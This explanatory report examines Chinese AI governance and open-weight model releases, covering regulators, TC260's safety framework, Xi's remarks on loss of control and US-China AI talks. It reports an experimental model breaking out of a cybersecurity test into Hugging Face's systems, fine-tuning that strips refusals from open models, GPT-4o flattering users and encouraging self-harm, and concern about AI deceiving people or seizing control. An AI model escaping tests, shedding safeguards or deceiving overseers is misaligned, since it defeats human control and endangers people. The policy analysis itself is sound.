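# China's government, frontier AI risk and the open release of powerful models

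## What are open-weight models, and who makes AI policy in China?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answer to any input. Anyone with suitable computers can download the files, run the model without the developer's knowledge, and change it. Chinese companies have become the leading publishers of such models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a dozen Chinese organizations were releasing powerful ones by the end of 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users rate models against each other, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model. The Chinese government regulates AI services closely and could forbid these releases, but so far it has allowed them.

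A language model answers a question by converting the text into numbers and combining them with its weights in a long series of calculations. This produces a likely next word, and the model repeats the process until the answer is complete. Kimi K2, from the startup Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, while the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 0.6 billion. Models of around a billion weights can run on a phone. The files are free, but the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as the Stanford scholar Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese officials and companies usually call all of these models "open source", but many developers elsewhere reserve that term for models that come with their training data and code, which few companies publish.

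A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer can read those requests, block some of them, close an abuser's account and quickly replace a faulty model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples, but this also happens on the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, places the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully private models to ones released with code, data and no restrictions on use.

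### What a developer gives up

Developers protect a hosted model with filters that screen requests and answers, and they monitor it for misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that a company can publish its filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is harder to remove because it is part of the weights. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and thousands of text models that were deliberately modified to remove refusals are already in circulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the work slow and expensive.

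A developer also cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model of August 2025, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by early 2026. Hosting sites can delete model files, which deters many casual misusers, but a determined one can find another copy or may already have one. If the developer publishes a corrected version, users can ignore it. Because the risks cross borders and no one can reverse a release, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a shared international concern, whichever country the models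 come from.

It is harder to say how much danger this adds. Cleverly written prompts can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, and thieves could steal their weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case up to December 2025. Openness also helps safety research. Outside scientists could study DeepSeek's R1 closely because they had the files. And developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, on the reasoning that it is harder to teach a model something it never learned than to remove a refusal. According to the same review, this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues cite a failure with gpt-oss as well as successes with biological knowledge, and they leave open whether the method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

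Policymakers often ask about marginal risk, the harm that one more release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. This is a sensible test for a single model, but it can mislead when applied to a long run of releases, because many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

Open release fits poorly with the way China regulates AI. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public to stop illegal output, act against users who break the law, keep records and report to the authorities. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the state. These duties all depend on a provider that stands between the model and the user.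 Someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately has no provider, and someone who does so abroad is also mostly beyond the Chinese government's reach. This raises the question of why a state that values control would let companies give away models that it cannot monitor afterwards.

Webster infers from the absence of a ban that officials must not have regarded the recent flagship models as an unacceptable risk, since Beijing has legal and other means of stopping a release. Webster also wonders whether the puzzle is a real one, because it rests on outsiders' theories of how Chinese leaders perceive threats, and compares it to the years American scholars spent asking why China had not become a democracy. But a government may also leave a release alone because nobody had the job of weighing the risk, and the way China divides up AI policy makes that explanation plausible.

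### Who decides

The Communist Party holds real power and directs the government through its own commissions and through Party committees inside state bodies. Under the Party's leader, Xi Jinping, two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, its top body, oversee much of AI policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the commission above the internet regulator, and warnings about AI from either body can reach the top leadership quickly. Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and the national science programme. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes the system as fragmented by design, with Xi balancing senior leaders' responsibilities instead of putting one of them in charge of AI.

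State bodies below this level write almost all the rules. The table draws on the Asia Society's account and on *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan warns that outsiders can only partly see how these offices compete.

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| State Council | China's cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang. Issues the big development plans, such as the national AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025 for spreading AI through the economy |
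| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; registers public AI services and has them tested before launch |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee, under the CAC. Sets the technical tests that go with CAC rules and issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planner. Coordinates AI policy among ministries and leads AI+ |
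| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI and the standards for them |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding and long-range strategy; advises the leadership through a Party science commission |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls |

The CAC matters most for models that Chinese consumers will use, because these must go through its registration system to enter the domestic market. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Consistent with that background, Sheehan says the agency concentrated for most of the past five years on the political risks of what models might write. The CAC and its subordinate bodies have taken up cyberattacks and, in the framework, loss of human control only in the last two years or so.

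The NDRC focuses mainly on economic growth. Party leaders apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, but they never announced the role, and Sheehan cannot tell how well the coordination works. One sign of the NDRC's rise is that it is listed second among the signatories of the 2023 Measures, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) treats the order of signatures as one gauge of bureaucratic rank.

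The Ministry of Commerce, which proposed export controls on some AI technologies in October 2026, has real power over what leaves the country. However, a higher-ranking body such as the National Development and Reform Commission can step in when a case involves strategic technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology often works jointly with other agencies. In April 2026, it and nine others issued rules on ethics reviews for AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The legislature removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

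The Asia Society found that, as of June 2026, no Chinese body had both the skill to evaluate the most advanced models and the authority to act on the results. Laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have some of the skill, while the CAC and the security ministries have authority, each over its own field. (The Asia Society found a similar gap in Washington.) So Webster's "officials" may not have been a group that reviewed each model's test results and approved the model.

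Companies initially decide what to publish. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba, the country's largest cloud provider, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University, has state investors and makes the GLM models. The startup MiniMax also publishes open models, as do large technology firms such as ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state had mostly helped such companies indirectly, through trained engineers, research funding and computing infrastructure. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct support before it became famous.

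### Development, security and *anquan*

Officials throughout this system work under the same formula. Article 3 of the 2023 Measures commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security". Xi had expressed the same idea in 2014, saying that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development." In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT applied the formula to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls this the "familiar dual-track playbook".

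The formula does not specify which aim takes priority when the two conflict, and the balance between them has shifted considerably. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. It cracked down on Chinese technology companies between 2020 and 2022, when it was confident in the country's facial recognition and the economy was recovering, then relaxed after ChatGPT came out. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan expressed the new mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, security can itself be an argument for open release. Under Singer and Sheehan's theory, DeepSeek's success should have led Beijing to tighten control again, but it came while the economy was weak. Chinese leaders had not faced that combination of technological strength and economic weakness since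 they began to take AI seriously in 2017.

The formula is also hard to translate, because *anquan*, the Chinese word behind "security", can mean "safety" too. TC260 used "security" in its own English title for a standard on chatbots and similar services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, kept that title for its translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. But CSET itself mostly translated *anquan* as "safety", and it had published an earlier version as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Depending on context, *anquan* can mean protecting against hackers, suppressing forbidden political content, or keeping an AI system from causing a disaster. In July 2024 a Party plenum called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Some observers then expected formal government work on frontier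 risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, but months passed with no clear sign of a body to do it. An official statement about *anquan* is good evidence of concern about frontier risk only if it names that risk.

### How much weight each kind of source can bear

Laws and regulations come first because they bind companies and carry penalties. China has no general AI law. Zhang, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, reported that the State Council's work plan confirmed in May 2026 that one was in preparation. In November, Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that the government had promised to speed up the work, but that there was still no national statute. Most of the binding rules are therefore measures issued by the CAC and other agencies. Under the 2023 Measures, the main example, a company that refuses to correct a violation can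 lose the right to offer its service.

A published draft shows what an agency wants, but the final rules may differ. The CAC's draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, released for comment in April 2023, required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of their training data, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. After scholars objected and companies lobbied, the final version requires "effective measures" to increase accuracy. Technical standards, such as TC260's requirements for generative AI, create less law than a draft eventually might, but they can affect companies sooner because they specify how to comply with rules already in force.

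Leaders' speeches are not legally binding, but they guide the people who write the rules, so a speech by Xi can carry more political weight than any standard. Speeches can mislead when quoted selectively. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for "open source and openness", which some readers took as a settled endorsement of open weights, but in the same speech he asked officials to "ensure security and controllability". National plans have a similar status. The 2026–2030 plan sets an agenda that agencies must still turn into rules. It is the first Five-Year Plan to include AI safety, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026).

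State media are reliable guides to what the authorities want people to hear. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wanted such a system built swiftly. The report shows a senior official's position and implies that the system was not yet complete. Scholars' proposals have even less authority. Academics at the China University of Political Science and Law have written a draft AI law, but it has no legal effect, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* makes clear. The draft is not a government bill, though the events of 2023 show that the government sometimes does what scholars recommend.

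Press reports from unnamed sources come last. For example, Singer and Sheehan repeat, with due caution, a story that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Such reports can be true and important, since Beijing does not announce everything it orders, but outsiders have no published text to check them against.

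## What do China's leaders and official documents say about the gravest AI risks?

Chinese official texts have called for AI to stay under human control since 2021. That year, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, led by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published a set of ethical norms. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, believes the standard wording began with those norms. The wording reappeared in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi proposed to other countries. This gave the advisers' wording Xi's personal backing, and officials have repeated it ever since.

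The Initiative also briefly encouraged open source, and it criticized unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI." In it, Xi asked for both human control and open source but did not discuss whether open release could make control harder.

Chinese officials used more vivid language abroad. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, gives several examples. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that regulation had to keep AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse" and that people must always be able to press a stop button. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later, at Davos, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that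 "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. These statements show what Beijing wanted foreign governments to hear. Ding was warning about rivalry between states as much as about the technology, and he went on to call for rules under the United Nations.

At home the language was vaguer. The Third Plenum, a Party meeting in July 2024, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, but listed it among public safety measures and named no particular danger. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held its first study session on AI since October 2018, as ChinaTalk (2025) noted. At these sessions an expert lectures, Xi makes closing remarks, and state media publish a summary. Xi called for home-grown and "controllable" chips and basic software, meaning that China should control its own supplies. A contributor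 to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, a set of specialists' comments from Stanford University, read this as a response to American technology controls. The summary also included a call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a list that Xi has used again since.

None of these statements explained how AI might escape control or what developers should do to prevent it. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards tried to answer both questions.

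### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and the second on 15 September 2025. Neither version is binding. DataGuidance's *China: Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* notes that the first is neither a law nor a national standard. The CAC, which guided the work, called the second a "technical document" in the announcement that appears in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

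The framework can still affect companies later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Within four months of the first version's release, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. The second version's acknowledgements name research laboratories, universities and companies, including Huawei and Alibaba. The framework probably reflects what regulators, scientists and the industry could agree on.

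TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns that AI could greatly lower the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that developers keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data and be able to trace what their systems are finally used for. A developer that publishes its model's weights can still filter the training data, but it can trace use only on its own servers.

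The second version explains the danger in more detail. TC260 wrote of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons and acknowledged that the broad datasets used to train models may include the basic science behind them. It added that some systems also look up documents while they answer, which extremists could exploit to acquire the relevant know-how. The committee again recommended excluding the sensitive data from training, but this gives less protection if a model can look up what its developer left out.

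**Loss of human control.** In the first version, TC260 already saw a risk of AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". But the committee listed this last among ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. Its table of countermeasures gives only one measure against the risk, that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help if a power company's software malfunctioned, but they are a limited response to an AI that tries to seize control.

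In 2025 TC260 treated the risk more seriously. Jiang (2025) quotes the new wording in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily: nobody can rule out sudden leaps in AI's intelligence that create "risks of vying with humanity for control". The committee also added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with human control, it asks that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations" TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator shut a system down at once. As with filters, someone who runs downloaded weights can omit these controls.

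**Open release.** The change here was larger. In 2024 TC260 presented open source almost entirely as a benefit. It recommended making AI technology available "under open-source terms" in a paragraph on supply-chain security, a subject it had raised because some countries use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software. The committee did warn that flaws in a foundation model, the general model on which others are built, could pass to models adapted from it, but it did not connect the problem with published weights. (It also wrote, in half a sentence, that companies providing models abroad should comply with export controls. This was two years before the commerce ministry proposed controls on AI models.)

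TC260's 2025 preface named efficient open-source models among the developments that prompted the revision, because they made AI much easier to deploy. According to Sheehan and Singer, the second version contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It says that defects in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

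TC260 acknowledged the misuse problem, but its one-sentence countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of the flaws that open-source and foundation models pass on. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. Better assessment could catch defects that a developer passes on by accident, but it would do little about a criminal who retrains a sound model.

The second version also introduced a scheme for sorting AI risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal grading standard, and it wants each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme to their own field.

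The scheme suits a bank's chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic tool better than an open-weight model. Two of the factors describe how a model is used, but when a company publishes weights, no one knows yet what people will do with them or how many will do it. A regulator could judge only the model's intelligence and would have to guess at the other two factors. It is also unclear which sector's regulator would be responsible. In 2024, TC260 had suggested a more suitable approach: registering all systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity.

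The second version covers nearly thirty risks, so it is also unclear how much the gravest ones matter to the authorities compared with the others. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the regulators' main concern.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi's published remarks on AI risk became more pointed during 2026. On 30 January he spoke to the Politburo about "future industries". In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), he asked officials only to "guard against related risks". About four months later the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech itself, in which Xi called for systems to deal in advance with new risks. The first he named was technology going out of control (*jishu shikong*), followed by ethical failures and the abuse of data. State media had left the strongest words out of the summary, which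 is a reason for caution about the April 2025 session, since outsiders know it mainly from a similar summary.

On 8 July Xi told a gathering of the country's scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was "increasingly evident". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes the change in tone as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. He opened it with what Sheehan calls his most in-depth discussion of AI to date.

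In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) offered "four observations": countries should be open with one another and let innovation drive growth; keep AI "secure and controllable"; prevent AI from eroding the diversity of the world's civilizations; and govern the technology together, with an important role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries. Only one of the four is about safety, and Xi ended it by objecting to countries that stretch national security too far, which Sheehan reads as a criticism of the United States. In much of the rest, Xi offered help to poorer countries, including 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for thirty of them.

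Xi mentioned open source once, in the observation on growth, where he said that countries should seize a rare opportunity "to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Foreign specialists had been debating whether Beijing might stop companies from releasing their most advanced models, and they disagreed about what the line meant. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, saw it as a notable sign that China was not ready to give up open source. Sheehan thinks it restates existing policy, in wording close to that of 2023. He had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed, because open models are China's best selling point with the countries Xi was addressing.

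Sheehan's reading fits the text better. Xi did not mention weights or say whether the encouragement extends to the most capable models, and the line comes in a passage about industry. The next word, "openness", usually refers to trade and investment in Chinese official speech. Schaefer also expected limits, and predicted that Xi's demand for new laws and risk monitoring would soon lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

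In the more detailed observation on safety, Xi asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent malicious use and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan advises against reading too much into such terms, which someone worried about rogue AI could easily take as a plan for dealing with it. Sheehan's reason is that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mostly about forbidden content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

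Near the end, Xi quoted an ancient saying that the wise adapt to changes. He said AI was advancing "at a staggering speed", so governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A more literal translation is that the faster AI develops, the more promptly officials must improve the measures against loss of control. To Sheehan, the ancient saying suggests that Xi was describing the current plan and keeping the right to change it, though he admits he may be over-reading. If he is right, the line on open source describes policy as of July 2026 and is not a commitment to keep it.

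### What "loss of control" can mean

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the forum, says this was the first known time that Xi had spoken of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. MIRI summarizes the passage as a warning that AI could escape human control, which goes a little further than Xi did, because the Chinese words for "controllable" (*kekong*) and "loss of control" (*shikong*) have several official uses.

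Sheehan traces some of this history. In the 2010s, "controllable" AI loosely meant technology over which the Chinese state had sovereign control. The idea that humanity might lose control of AI entered official texts in the early 2020s. More recently, officials have also used the terms for AI-run industrial systems that go wrong. The table lists two more uses, one from the second Framework and one from *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, an essay that *Qiushi* published under a pen name two days before Xi spoke in Shanghai.

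| What people should keep control of | Example |
|---|---|
| China's own technology supplies | Xi's call for "controllable" chips and software in April 2025 |
| AI systems in industry and public services | Framework 1.0, on failures in energy, finance and transport |
| Knowledge of how to make weapons | Framework 2.0, on nuclear, biological and chemical arms |
| AI that pursues power for itself | Both versions of the Framework |
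| Their own judgement | The *Qiushi* essay of July 2026 |

These concerns lead to different views of open release. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers has good reason to favor it, and TC260 recommended open source under supply-chain security largely for that reason. The strongest reason to restrict it is fear that weapons knowledge will spread, since no one can recall a published model. Fear of AI that seeks power is another reason to restrict it, because no single operator could shut down every copy. The *Qiushi* essay has almost no bearing on the question, because its author worries that people will submit to algorithms and become "data nodes and objects of computation", a danger that would be the same if every model were closed.

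So Xi's closing line does not by itself show that he fears rogue AI. The broader reading is still reasonable, because earlier in the speech he used the standard phrase about keeping AI under human control, which Sheehan says refers explicitly to humanity's control over the technology. Arcesati, however, does not find it clear that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people intend. She takes the *Qiushi* essay as a sign that the Party may be leaning towards a wider idea of control that includes human judgement and power.

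### Do officials think AI could end humanity?

At the same Security Council meeting where Zhang Jun spoke of a runaway horse, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said there was a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. Zeng has also signed two international statements, one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and one comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people and called for attention to "existential risks". Both scientists, like Xue Lan, help lead China's AI safety network, but they were not stating government policy, and MIRI chose their remarks to show that China might cooperate on the problem.

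Xi has been much more restrained. In his Shanghai speech, he did not mention extinction or any threat to human survival. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm, but some thirty governments negotiated that text at a British summit.

The second Framework comes closest. Besides the sentence about AI vying with humanity for control, it warns that misuse could even have catastrophic effects. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the new principle on loss of control must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. He also said that the document had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory listed humanity's long-term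 survival among the things the Framework is meant to protect.

These commentaries matter because the regulator published Wang's, and because experts like these help explain the Framework to the officials who must apply it. But they are interpretations of a non-binding text. TC260 itself said that a future takeover of humanity "cannot be excluded", and did not estimate how likely it was or when it might happen. In short, a technical body under the CAC has accepted the risk as possible, some advisers treat it as serious, and the country's top leader has not publicly endorsed either view.

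### How sincere is the concern?

It is reasonable to call the official language formulaic. Leaders have repeated some of it almost word for word since 2021, through several generations of AI models. The Framework's countermeasures are mostly general, and the weakest one deals with open release. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks "in both rhetoric and practice".

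Such language also has diplomatic uses. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, points out in the DigiChina forum that as Chinese models catch up with American ones, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they too worry about safety, especially in markets where they want people to adopt Chinese AI. Lu leaves open whether the new tone is "strategic or opportunistic".

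But diplomacy does not fully explain these warnings. Xi named loss of control when he spoke to the Politburo in January 2026, and the official summary left it out, which would be odd if the purpose had been to impress foreigners. He was discussing future industries in general, however, so the remark is weaker evidence of a fear of AI specifically. The CAC released the second Framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, although it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this and from the first version's effect on Chinese standards that the Framework's main audience was domestic. Xi's warning about loss of control at the end of the Shanghai speech was also unexpected, because he was addressing developing countries and investors he was trying to attract.

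The content of leaders' remarks has also changed. Lu recalls that leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in passing, and that they regarded the dangers of the underlying models as distant while Chinese models lagged behind. This would explain why they paid more attention as the gap closed. China's safety researchers also shifted their focus from bias and deepfakes towards weapons and loss of control, according to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech*. Xi now uses some of the experts' vocabulary. In Shanghai he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", terms that Sheehan thinks first became prominent through the second Framework, ten months earlier. The phrase about human control had likewise passed from Xue's committee to Xi's Initiative.

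On balance, the evidence suggests that official concern about the gravest AI risks is real and growing, though rather unspecific. There is much weaker evidence that this concern extends to open weights. TC260 linked open weights to these risks, but in a non-binding document. Xi mentioned open source and loss of control in separate parts of his speech and did not connect them. Sheehan expects people throughout the Chinese system to quote Xi in support of their own aims, in anything from regulatory disputes to grant applications. His words can now be used both by researchers seeking money to study loss of control and by companies that want to keep publishing their models.

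## Does Beijing see foreign calls for AI restraint as safety policy or as containment?

China has taken part in international AI safety talks since governments began holding them in 2023, but it has signed general texts more readily than specific ones. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed to study the risks of the most capable models together, but each country remained free to choose its own policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers promised to work on defining when a model's risks would be severe. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it signed a vaguer statement that the United States and Britain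 refused to sign. Governments decline to sign for many reasons, so the Seoul case is only weak evidence that Beijing objects to risk thresholds.

Scientists have agreed on much more. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do these things. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants called for emergency plans and for ways to verify that developers respect such limits. The participants spoke only for themselves, and the red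 lines are not binding. Developers of open-weight models would find the red line on weapons especially hard to respect, because users can remove a model's refusals.

### The dialogue with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The talks produced no joint text, and China says its delegation used them to protest American restrictions on its AI industry. Talks resumed only under President Trump, and the two countries agreed on a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, so safety is not Washington's only motive either.

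On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce counts the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

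Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. A day later, both governments announced a standing dialogue. The two accounts are consistent if "formal" means a signed text, since the brief Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), doesn't mention one. The White House announcement used the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

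The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent claimed a more specific result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The table compares the two governments' public accounts. Its entry on testing comes from Bessent's 10 November speech, which appears in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

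| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits; next round in November | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed, as a direct line for serious incidents |
| Testing models before release | No mention | The two sides expect to exchange best practices |
| AI in military decisions | No mention | The leaders agreed that humans should always take part |

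Bessent could still be right, even though the Chinese column does not mention the commitment. Official accounts of summits are selective, and Xi had already agreed with Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But it is difficult to hold China to a commitment that only the United States has announced.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, Caixin said it was still due that month. On 8 December, the Global Times report *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) said only that the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the incident channel was also incomplete in mid-November, when neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning.

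Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has described some of the Chinese side's aims for the November AI talks with the United States. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces its commentary. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that they had left specific questions for November because time had been very short in September. The account then named three. It said the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They should also settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one of them fails to report. Finally, China should have a full part in wider discussions of AI, and more countries should be heard. The commentary relies on unnamed officials and does not commit the ministry to anything. Still,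 its proposal on incident reporting is more practical than most of what Chinese leaders have said about loss of control.

One such incident happened in the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model after commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, as Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026).

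A warning channel would help most with a closed model, because its developer can still stop it. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, a warning comes too late to contain it. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that reporting works only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Abiri placed the obstacle in the United States, where an idea opposed to such duties had become policy. Testing before release is the item on the American list that matters most for open weights, but neither Xinhua's announcement nor Yuyuan Tantian's commentary included it.

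### The distillation dispute

While the diplomats prepared these talks, the two governments were quarrelling over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The quarrel is about distilling a competitor's closed model through its API, usually against the terms of use. The copy can acquire some of the original's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. It does not acquire the original developer's guardrails, so distillation is a safety issue as well as a commercial one.

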